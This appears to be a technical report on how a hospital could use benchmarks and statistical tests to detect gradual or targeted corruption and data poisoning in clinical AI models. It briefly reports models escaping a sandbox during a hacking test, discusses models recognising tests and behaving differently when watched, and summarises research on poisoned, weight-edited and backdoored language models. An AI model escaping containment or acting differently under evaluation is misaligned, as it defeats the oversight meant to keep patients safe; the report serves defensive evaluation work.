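Acquired contamination depends on what the model does during a given run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording the precautions taken against it with each score. They don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a precaution, because that relies on the model to obey. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their sandbox and reached other companies' systems.

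### Replacing questions as the world changes

Even a benchmark that never leaks becomes outdated. If the hospital's test contains no images from a scanner bought last year, it will miss corruption that affects only that scanner. Correct answers change too. Suppose 5% of a clinical model's test questions concern a treatment that doctors no longer recommend. A model that has learned the new advice could then score five percentage points lower than an outdated one, without any corruption.

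Replacing questions often also limits leaks. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the risk of contamination grows as a fixed benchmark ages, but that fixed questions make results easier to compare. LiveBench, a public test built from recent material, replaces about one-sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position* (2026). After its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities because the original questions might have leaked. A set that small can reveal a large difference, but it can't measure a small decline because each question is worth five percentage points.

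Replacing every question at once would make it impossible to tell a worse model from a harder test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) therefore calls for explicit links between versions of a benchmark. The hospital could replace 100 of its 600 questions each quarter and run the outgoing and incoming questions side by side on both the current model and an archived one. Suppose it gets these scores:

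| Model | Outgoing questions | Incoming questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived first version | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Current version | 90% | 81% | 9 points |

The archived model scores 86% on the incoming questions, four points lower than on the outgoing ones. If the current model were equally good, it should score about the same, so its 81% suggests a five-point decline that the outgoing questions did not show. The outgoing questions may have leaked, or the corruption may affect only newer kinds of case. With 100 questions in each set, chance could also explain the difference, so the hospital should repeat the comparison with more questions before acting on it.

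Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, recommend rerunning a fixed set, adding a newer one and reporting the two separately. In their tests, they gave models passages containing false answers and measured how often the models repeated those answers. A prompt that told Llama 4 Maverick to check the passage but still answer from it raised this rate by 6 percentage points on older events and lowered it by 12 on newer ones. Combining the sets would have shown a fall of about 3 points and hidden the increase on older events.

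The hospital should also keep a small core of questions that it replaces only if an answer becomes wrong, so that it can compare every new model with the first one. Among the other questions, it may also consider retiring those that rarely flip.

### Choosing the questions

A broad set of ordinary cases can show general decline, such as the effect of a software fault that shuffles labels. The set should roughly match the mix of patients the model sees.

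Because an average score can hide targeted corruption, the operator also needs separate scores for slices, which are groups of questions on one population or topic. Suppose a test includes 20 pneumonia images from a small demographic group. A fall in accuracy from 85% to 50% would be visible in that group's score, but an accuracy of 85% on so few images has a standard error of eight points. With 200 images from the group, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. The hospital would then need to give the extra images less weight in the overall average.

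The benchmark should also have a separate slice for each possible source of bad data, such as each hospital, scanner and labelling tool. A fault in one tool would then lower that tool's score sharply instead of lowering the average slightly.

Probes cover individual facts and behaviours, starting with those whose corruption would do the most harm. For a clinical language model, these might include maximum doses, dangerous drug combinations and symptoms that require an ambulance. The hospital could ask about each fact in several ways and add a similar question about another drug. If the answers change for only one drug, targeted corruption is more likely than general decline. The number of probes the hospital needs depends on how narrow the corruption might be. NSA also recommends keeping a repository of observed biased outputs, which could supply new probes.

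If the model consults documents, the hospital should ask some probes with the documents and some without. Lai and Huang used questions without a passage to find out what each model already knew. If a model answers correctly alone but wrongly with the hospital's documents, the problem may be in the documents rather than the model's weights. The prompt must stay the same between runs. On questions about older events, OpenAI's o4-mini repeated the false answer 33.9% of the time under one prompt and 87.0% under another.

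### What official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance recommends that operators verify and validate a model whenever new data or user feedback enters it. For the hospital, that means testing every quarterly version before release. Operators should also keep training, development and evaluation data separate. If the training database fails a certificate check, they should stop the training run and audit the whole database. For health care and other high-stakes uses, the guidance recommends continuously monitoring performance and directly analyzing the input data.

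Its advice on interpreting the results is less suitable for slow corruption. NSA and its partners consider gradual changes more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. They also recommend regularly retraining on the latest data to correct drift. An operator who followed this advice could mistake slow corruption for drift and retrain the model on more corrupted data.

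According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, standard measures such as accuracy can usually detect broad poisoning because the damage is large, whereas targeted poisoning affects only a few samples. NIST also suggests that preventing broad poisoning during training may be better than catching it during testing or deployment.

### When a model recognises the test

A benchmark result applies to deployment only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. An X-ray classifier may behave differently because engineers tested it on uncompressed images, while the hospital's software compresses them. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and respond differently.

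*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising tests than it did for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz predicts that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

If a corrupted model gets better at recognising tests, its corruption could appear to shrink. Suppose a clinical model recommends the wrong drug in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of test questions, its error rate on the benchmark will be 8%. If a later version recognises 60%, that rate will fall to 4%, even though the error rate in ordinary conversations is still 10%.

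Operators can make it harder for the model to recognize test questions by writing them in the style of real messages and sending them through the same interface, with the same instructions and tools. They should also have independent experts check a random sample of real conversations. If the model makes more errors in those conversations than on similar benchmark questions, operators should not rely on the benchmark score until someone has explained the difference.

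## Detecting small losses between benchmark runs

Suppose one version of the hospital's X-ray model reads 540 of 600 benchmark images correctly and the next version reads 530. The score has fallen from 90% to 88.3%, which could be chance or the start of a steady decline. If the engineers treat the two scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. A fall at least this large would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so they would probably ignore it.

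But the scores are not independent, because both versions read the same images. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard images, both scores will be lower and the gap between them will barely change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference as

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / n,

where A and B are the two versions' scores on a question and n is the number of questions. Treating the scores as independent leaves out the covariance. Successive versions of one model agree on most questions, so the covariance is large and leaving it out greatly overstates the uncertainty.

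### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it at Amazon to check whether a language model has lost accuracy. It starts from a two-by-two table of how the versions did on each question. For the hospital, the table might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
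|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 525 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 55 |

The versions agree on 580 images, which provide no evidence about which version is better. The other 20 are flips, questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that the new version newly gets wrong, here 15, and c the number it newly gets right, here 5. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

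p-value = sum from k = b to b + c of C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, the sum gives a probability of 21,700/1,048,576, or about 0.021. This is below the engineers' 5% false alarm rate, so they would investigate. They would have dismissed the same scores under the earlier calculation, which gave 18%.

The test is exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation to it. It is one-sided because the engineers are looking only for losses. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.041.

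### How many questions a benchmark needs

If the versions are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(p/N), where N is the number of questions and p is now the flip rate, not the p-value. To detect a loss of d with a chosen power, the benchmark needs about

N = (z_alpha + z_power)² × p / d²

questions. For a 5% false alarm rate, z_alpha is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_power is 0.842. The table applies the formula to three flip rates.

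| Loss to detect | 5% of answers flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 0.3 points | 34,000 | 69,000 | 137,000 |

Detecting a loss one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many questions. A higher flip rate also makes a given loss harder to detect, because more answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. With a flip rate of 3.3%, a test on the hospital's 600 images would detect a loss of about 1.9 points 80% of the time.

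Miller's version of the formula is two-sided, which requires about 27% more questions for the same power. An operator who uses a general-purpose calculator could end up with far too few questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a comparison between scores of 65% and 60% that needed 1,028 questions. With three of the five formulas and tools examined, a user who applied a common adjustment for paired data to the output would get 515.

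These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If the benchmark has four images from each of 150 patients, a version that misreads one may well misread the others. The required number of questions then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of questions in each cluster and r is how strongly the score differences within a cluster are correlated. With m = 4 and r = 0.2, the hospital would need 60% more images.

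The effect can be much larger when one subject accounts for most of the gap between two models. In one of Kotawala's comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the number of questions needed rose from about 430 to 13,600 after allowing for clustering by subject. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. When most of the flips are in one cluster, a small p-value is therefore weaker evidence of a general decline than it looks. But the cluster may be worth investigating, since corruption from one source could produce the same pattern.

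### What the Amazon experiments found

Kübler and colleagues tested language models before and after engineers compressed them or changed how they were run. They did not study poisoning. Most experiments used six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, but those on the 70-billion-parameter model used only five, with 20,282 questions. The table shows some of the results. A negative loss means the score rose.

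| Model and change | Loss, in points | Answers flipped | p-value, all questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, same command run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, different hardware | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, one 8-bit version (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.0000169 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | Below 0.00000000000001 |
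| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, another 8-bit version (FP8-dynamic) | 0.20 | 3.2% | 0.063 |

The cache holds intermediate results about the text a model has already processed. When the researchers stored it in 8-bit numbers on the smaller model, 1,241 answers went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. The p-value for that imbalance is 0.0000169. If they had treated the two sets of scores as independent, it would have been about 0.04.

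They also ran the smaller model in four setups that should not affect its accuracy, including on different hardware and with different serving software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped, but the test flagged none of the four setups.

The evidence for detecting losses of 0.3 points is weaker. The 0.29-point loss had a p-value of 0.025, but it came from one of four compressed versions of the larger model that the researchers tested. If they had divided the 5% false alarm rate among the four, the loss would not have counted as significant. According to the power formula, such a test would detect a real loss of that size only about 64% of the time.

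The results also show why a fixed limit on flips is a poor alarm. The FP8 version of the smaller model flipped almost as many answers as the version with the 8-bit cache, but only the 8-bit cache version lost accuracy. An alarm set at 5% flips would have flagged both versions, while one set at a two-point loss would have missed both. The balance between b and c distinguishes them.

The experiments suggest that the calculation could also detect broad damage from poisoning, since it is the same whatever changed the answers. They provide much less evidence that it could detect damage to a handful of facts, because most compression affects many kinds of question at once.

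### Combining several benchmarks

An operator with several benchmarks, or several slices of one, has to reach one decision from many tables. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this.

The pooled test adds up b and c across all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. It is most powerful when a loss affects all the benchmarks equally, but it can miss a loss confined to one of them.

The max drop test computes z = (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark, where b is the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and c is the number that changed from wrong to right, and takes the largest z. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a value that large, it randomly assigns each changed answer to b or c with equal probability, finds the largest z again, and repeats this many times.

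Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding up their logarithms. For T benchmarks, it compares

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Two benchmarks with p-values of 0.08 and 0.10 give a combined p-value of 0.047, although neither would raise an alarm at 5%.

The choice mattered for one of the compressed Llama models. With 8-bit weights, it lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, 17 answers got worse and only 4 got better. The max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013. Because the researchers tested 13 compressed versions, the GPQA drop could still be due to chance, and an operator would need to test the model on more science questions to find out.

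Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests is significant at 5%. The overall false alarm rate could then be as high as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. A hospital that wants to keep the overall rate within 5% could run each test at 1.67%. The max drop test is the most useful of the three for detecting corruption aimed at one group of patients, provided the group has its own slice.

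### Dropping questions that rarely flip

Questions on which the versions agree use compute but add no evidence, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its choice of words. The model got 5,604 questions either right every time or wrong every time. They then checked how many real flips they would have lost by dropping those questions.

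| Change to the model | Flips on all questions | Flips after dropping the stable ones | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache | 1,864 | 1,662 | 11% |
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 14% |

Cutting the benchmark almost in half while missing about one flip in eight is a good tradeoff for detecting general decline, but a much worse one for detecting targeted corruption. If a clinical language model gives the correct maximum dose of a drug in all ten runs, the engineers would drop that question. If an attacker later changes the dose the model gives, no question in the shortened benchmark could reveal it.

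McNemar's test can also understate the evidence from stable questions. Suppose a model answers 100 probes correctly in each of ten runs, and a new version gets three wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125, because it counts only the three changed answers and assumes each was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. But 1,000 answers without an error suggest an error rate below about 0.3%, and at that rate three or more errors in 100 would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The hospital could therefore use a shortened benchmark for frequent checks of general accuracy and run every stable probe before each release, with a separate and much stricter alarm for the probes.

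Reusing old results has the same drawback. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 benchmark runs of a data-analysis agent at Meta, where a full run of 519 questions took about three hours. One method skipped questions whose results had been stable over the past week and reused those results. It still ran 69% of the questions and missed the true score by an average of 1.54 points, compared with only 0.93 points when 67% of the questions were chosen at random. Skipping is even less suitable for finding corrupted facts, because a skipped question that the model used to answer correctly is still counted as correct.

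Meta instead adopted fixed subsets chosen to cover the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.4 points, too large to track losses of a few tenths of a point. She and Lin recommend also running the full benchmark periodically. They did not measure how many real losses the shorter versions would miss.

### Randomness between runs

An unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question. It usually picks its words partly at random, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that commercial services seldom guarantee repeatable output. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve the problem, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests are processed at the same time. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same command, 331 answers changed, and 328 of them were in a single mathematics benchmark, where they made up 6.6% of the answers.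 An operator should therefore measure how often answers normally change for each kind of question.

Small losses are especially hard to detect with small benchmarks. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) ran just over 100 everyday tasks on leading models every day for two weeks, and the scores fluctuated enough to change the models' ranking. With 105 questions and a 10% flip rate, a loss would have to be almost eight points for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

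Asking each question several times and averaging the results only partly reduces the randomness. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Repetition could narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems, which repetition does not change.

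Repeating each question can help more when the operator compares two versions, because differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel out. In Miller's hypothetical example of 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

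The engineers must not count repeated answers as separate questions. If they asked the hospital's 600 questions ten times and got identical results each time, they would count 150 flips one way and 50 the other. McNemar's test would then give a tiny p-value, even though the repeats added no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's scores on each question and use a permutation test. For each question, the computer randomly decides whether to swap the two versions' averages. It then recalculates the overall difference, and repeats the whole process many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these differences that are at least as large as the real one.

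The test was tried on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with 24 answers per question. A rerun with no changes scored 0.47 points higher, and the test did not flag it. Limiting how much text the model could handle lowered its score by seven points, which the test detected easily.

When a language model grades the answers, its grading can shift over time. *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with this problem, which can make a stable model appear to get better or worse. As a simple precaution, engineers can have the current grader re-mark a stored set of old answers. If the marks have changed, the engineers should check the grader before concluding that the model has changed.

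### Testing every week

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, its prompts or its document ranking changes, or the document collection has a major update. A hospital might also test every week in case something changes without its knowledge. If 52 weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

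The Bonferroni correction would solve this, but each test would need about 2.5 times as many questions to keep 80% power. It also requires the hospital to decide in advance how many tests it will run. Alpha spending does not. The operator sets a total false alarm probability for the life of the system and gives each test a smaller share of it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses shares of

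1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Successive tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the total false alarm rate, and these shares never add up to more than 1, however long the testing continues. With a total of 5%, the first test gets a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. By the 52nd test, the rate is 0.0018%, and the test needs about four times as many questions as a single 5% test. This makes the method awkward for detecting slow corruption, because the monitor becomes less sensitive as the damage builds up.

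The Bonferroni correction can also be stricter than necessary. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where developers repeatedly test modified medical models on one dataset. Its methods gain statistical power by reusing the share of the allowed false-positive rate assigned to successful tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive models.

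E-values accumulate evidence from week to week. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each flip will be a loss. If the model is no worse, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The operator can therefore check the total after every flip and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule to evaluate language models, raising an alarm at 1/alpha to keep the false alarm probability at or below alpha.

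A simple version multiplies the total by 1.2 for each answer that got worse and by 0.8 for each one that improved. If an answer is equally likely to get worse or improve, the average multiplier is 1. Suppose the hospital compares its current model with an archived one on a fresh set of images each week.

| Week | Answers that got worse | Answers that got better | Week's multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
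| 1 | 15 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 1.9 | 31.8 |

The alarm comes in week 3, although McNemar's test on that week alone would give a p-value of 0.18. Each week's test needs new images because the same images would tend to produce the same flips, which are not new evidence.

Being able to stop at any time makes a test less efficient. Kotawala tested an e-value that averages over many possible bets, using simulations based on real comparisons between language models. It raised false alarms in 3.5% and 4.3% of runs, as intended, but needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions as a single planned McNemar test. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also warns of a substantial loss of power when the number of questions has a fixed maximum. A hospital that tests only once a quarter may do better with four planned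 tests a year.

This kind of e-value can also be slow to detect corruption that begins after a long healthy period. A week with ten flips in each direction multiplies the total by 0.66, so 20 such weeks shrink the initial $1 to about $0.0003. If corruption begins then, the total has to grow about 70,000-fold to trigger the alarm. The e-detectors used for drift avoid this by starting a new bet at every step, much as CUSUM resets its total to zero. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses such restarts in monthly monitoring of deployed risk models.

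### Losses that add up across releases

Even a well-planned test will miss slow corruption if it compares each release only with the one before. Suppose a model loses 0.2 points on a 5,000-question benchmark in each of ten successive releases. Suppose also that about 10% of its answers flip between neighbouring releases, and 20% flip between the original and the tenth update.

| Comparison | Answers that got worse | Answers that got better | Loss | p-value |
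|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release with the previous one | 255 | 245 | 0.2 points | 0.34 |
| Tenth update with the original | 550 | 450 | 2 points | 0.0009 |

Each comparison with the previous release has only about a 12% chance of raising an alarm at the 5% significance level. By the tenth update, the comparison with the original has a 94% chance of raising one, even though twice as many answers flip in that comparison.

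Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem with updates to a diagnostic model. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell, so both dropped by 1.25 points every two updates.

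One policy compared each update only with the last approved version and allowed a loss of up to five points on either measure. Under this policy, both measures fell well below their original levels. Two other policies limited the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

Comparing only with the original also works poorly once the model has improved. In another simulation, the updates got better for a while, then alternated between worse and better. The policy that checked only against the first version performed worst, because an update could lose most of the earlier gains and still pass. If a hospital's model has risen from 85% to 92%, a corrupted update that scores 86% will still look better than the original. The hospital should therefore compare each release with the original, the previous release and the best version so far.

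These extra comparisons need not make approval much harder. In the stricter policies, Feng and colleagues test an update against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stop at the first failure. Because an update must pass every test, each test can use the full false approval rate without a correction for the number of tests. The limit on false approvals holds only if the patient population and the source of the data stay the same, so a hospital would have to check that its old questions still represented its patients.

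Before approving a release, the engineers should calculate the largest plausible loss given the results, rather than rely on the absence of an alarm. A p-value of 0.34 does not show that a release is as good as the last one, because a small benchmark would give a high p-value even after a serious loss. In the ten-release example, a measured loss of 0.2 points between consecutive releases has a standard error of 0.45, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the true loss is below about 0.9 points. If they allowed a loss of one point per release, each of the ten could pass while the total loss approached ten points. The limit should therefore apply to the total loss since the original release, or since the best release if that scored higher.

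The hospital also needs to keep the original model in working order. If it compares new answers with scores it recorded two years ago, changes in hardware and serving software will also cause flips. Running the archived model again, on the same machines and with the same settings as the new one, removes most of those extra flips.

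## How much targeted corruption the checks miss

Suppose corruption lowers the accuracy of a hospital's clinical language model from 90% to 10% on one topic, which accounts for 0.1% of the questions in a benchmark. The total score falls by only 0.08 percentage points. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong from one version to the next, the hospital would need about 970,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, according to the sample-size formula for McNemar's test.

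| Share of questions affected | Fall in total score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | 390 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 9,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 970,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 points | 97 million |

Targeted corruption is hard to detect mostly because retraining changes many other answers too. If only the corrupted answers changed, about 8,400 questions would be enough, because five answers going from right to wrong and none from wrong to right would give a p-value of 0.03.

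A few dozen questions on the corrupted topic would be enough to reveal the damage. On 24 such questions, about 19 answers would go from right to wrong, which would happen by chance about once in 500,000 comparisons. The hospital doesn't know in advance which topic is corrupted, but it could divide its subject into 1,000 topics and write 20 questions on each. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, it would have about an 80% chance of identifying the corrupted topic, provided no other answers on that topic flipped. This would take 20,000 questions, about one-fiftieth as many as detecting the damage from the total score.

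### Poisoned medical models with similar benchmark scores

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, measured both the targeted behaviour and the benchmark scores of poisoned models. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records, then fine-tuned models on answers to 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model on ordinary answers and another on answers that, depending on the task, discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs or ordered unnecessary tests.

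The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

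Ten questions about vaccination would almost certainly have revealed the poisoned vaccine model. But clean fine-tuning also raised MRI recommendations by 16 points, so a change in behaviour does not prove that someone poisoned the data. To interpret such a change, the hospital would need doctors to decide which patients should have had the scan.

The researchers then gave the GPT-4o models three public tests of medical knowledge. They concluded that the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones, and that this makes poisoning hard to detect. Their own standard errors only partly support that reading. If a clean model and a poisoned one have standard errors s₁ and s₂, the z-score of the loss is

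z = (clean score − poisoned score) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

The vaccine model's score on MedMCQA fell from 73.58% to 69.88%, with standard errors of 0.68 and 0.72 points. The loss of 3.70 points is about 3.7 times its standard error. The next table gives the loss in points for each pair of models, with z in brackets. A negative loss means the poisoned model scored higher.

| Task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
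|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 3.1 (1.9) | 3.7 (3.7) | 2.0 (0.9) |
| Prescribing | 0.6 (0.4) | 1.3 (1.4) | 6.5 (3.1) |
| Ordering tests | −1.3 (−0.8) | −0.3 (−0.4) | −2.7 (−1.3) |

Two losses remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, which raises the one-sided threshold to about 2.5. The calculation probably understates their significance because it treats the two scores as independent. The model that ordered unnecessary tests shows no loss.

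However, the standard errors account only for the choice of questions, and fine-tuning results also vary. The three clean models, each trained on a different task, scored 61.6%, 64.3% and 67.7% on PubMedQA. The poisoned prescribing model scored 61.2%, barely below the lowest of these, so its 6.5-point loss may be partly due to an unusually high score from the clean prescribing model. The vaccine model's loss on MedMCQA is more convincing, since all three clean models scored between 72.4% and 73.6%. Even so, a general loss of 3.7 points would not have given anyone a reason to check vaccination in particular.

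Yang and colleagues also trained the benchmarked models only on poisoned examples, whereas false labels make up 0.025% of the hospital's X-ray data. When they mixed clean and poisoned examples, harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share rose, and those for CT scans and X-rays levelled off at about 75%. A much smaller share of poisoned examples would presumably lower the benchmark scores less, so these results don't show that a benchmark could catch slow corruption.

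The researchers tried two checks that require no knowledge of the targeted topic. Rewording the patient notes reduced the attack's success on fine-tuned GPT-4o by an average of 43%, so inconsistent answers to reworded questions could be a warning sign. When the poisoned training data also contained reworded notes, rewording reduced the attack's success by only 10%. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, and its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all the malicious answers, which came with plausible medical reasons.

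### Smaller doses and single facts

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used a far smaller dose, replacing 0.001% of the tokens (pieces of text) in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%.

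Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful content. The F1 score, which reflects both missed content and false alarms, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flagged answers was a false alarm. This check needs no list of suspect topics, but it can cover only relationships in the database.

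A model's social bias can also change without much effect on its general test scores. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on text that looked harmless. The share of answers that a GPT-4o judge rated as biased about socioeconomic status rose from 18.8% to 80.4%. Scores on science, arithmetic and coding tests typically changed by no more than 0.1 points.

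Editing the weights can have a similarly narrow effect. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted 1,025 false biomedical facts by changing about 1% of a model's weights. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. The false facts also appeared when the researchers reworded their prompts, so a probe doesn't have to match the attacker's wording.

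A probe that tests a corrupted fact can still miss the corruption. In another test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the US medical licensing exam. After they inserted the statements into Llama-3 8B, the model changed its answers to only 36% of the questions. The hospital should therefore write several probes for each important fact.

### How many probes would reach the corruption

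Suppose corruption affects a share f of all topics, and the hospital asks m questions on topics it picks at random. The chance that at least one question concerns a corrupted topic is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Share of topics corrupted | 100 probes | 1,000 probes | 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Choosing questions at random is inefficient because it covers some topics several times and others not at all. If the hospital can list 1,000 topics and one is corrupted, asking one question on each topic will reach it, while 1,000 random questions have a 37% chance of missing it. But the hospital's list may omit the topic an attacker chose.

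A probe that reaches the corrupted topic may also fail to reveal the corruption. If only 36% of questions about a corrupted fact produce a changed answer, 3,000 random probes have a 66% chance of producing at least one, and the hospital would need about 8,300 probes for a 95% chance. The hospital must then distinguish that change from ordinary flips. At a 10% flip rate, 3,000 probes would produce about 300 flips, and only about three of the probes would concern the corrupted topic.

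The hospital could deal with this by asking more questions wherever an answer gets worse. In the example with an 80-point loss, about 150 of the 3,000 answers would get worse by chance. Engineers could write 20 new questions on each topic where the answer got worse and run both versions of the model on them. About 16 of the 20 answers would get worse on a corrupted topic, compared with one or two on most of the others. The two rounds need about 6,000 questions and have roughly a 90% chance of finding the corrupted topic. Using the total score would take 970,000 questions for an 80% chance. The second round needs new questions because engineers chose its topics based on changes in the first answers.

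Some evidence suggests that narrow tests work in practice. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that checks language models one task at a time for words or phrases that recur in a model's answers, ignoring those its base model also uses. Of 108 poisoned models, 53 showed the unwanted behaviour at least 60% of the time. In the audit of the targeted task, all 53 scored higher than clean models did in any of 430 evaluations, as did 24 of the 55 models with weaker attacks.

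The audit is best suited to corruption that changes a model's wording. It could miss a wrong drug dose, which might contain no unusual word. It also missed an attack that worked 92% of the time. The attack made the model write about birds in its verse, but the base model did that too, so the attack fell below the audit's alarm threshold.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

A backdoored model can answer every question on a topic correctly and still misbehave when the trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The trigger was meant to make the models write gibberish.

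One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, a share that a drift test has almost no chance of detecting. In the retail experiment by Pullu and colleagues, approximate MMD detected almost nothing when 0.29% to 0.57% of labels were false, a share at least 1,800 times as large.

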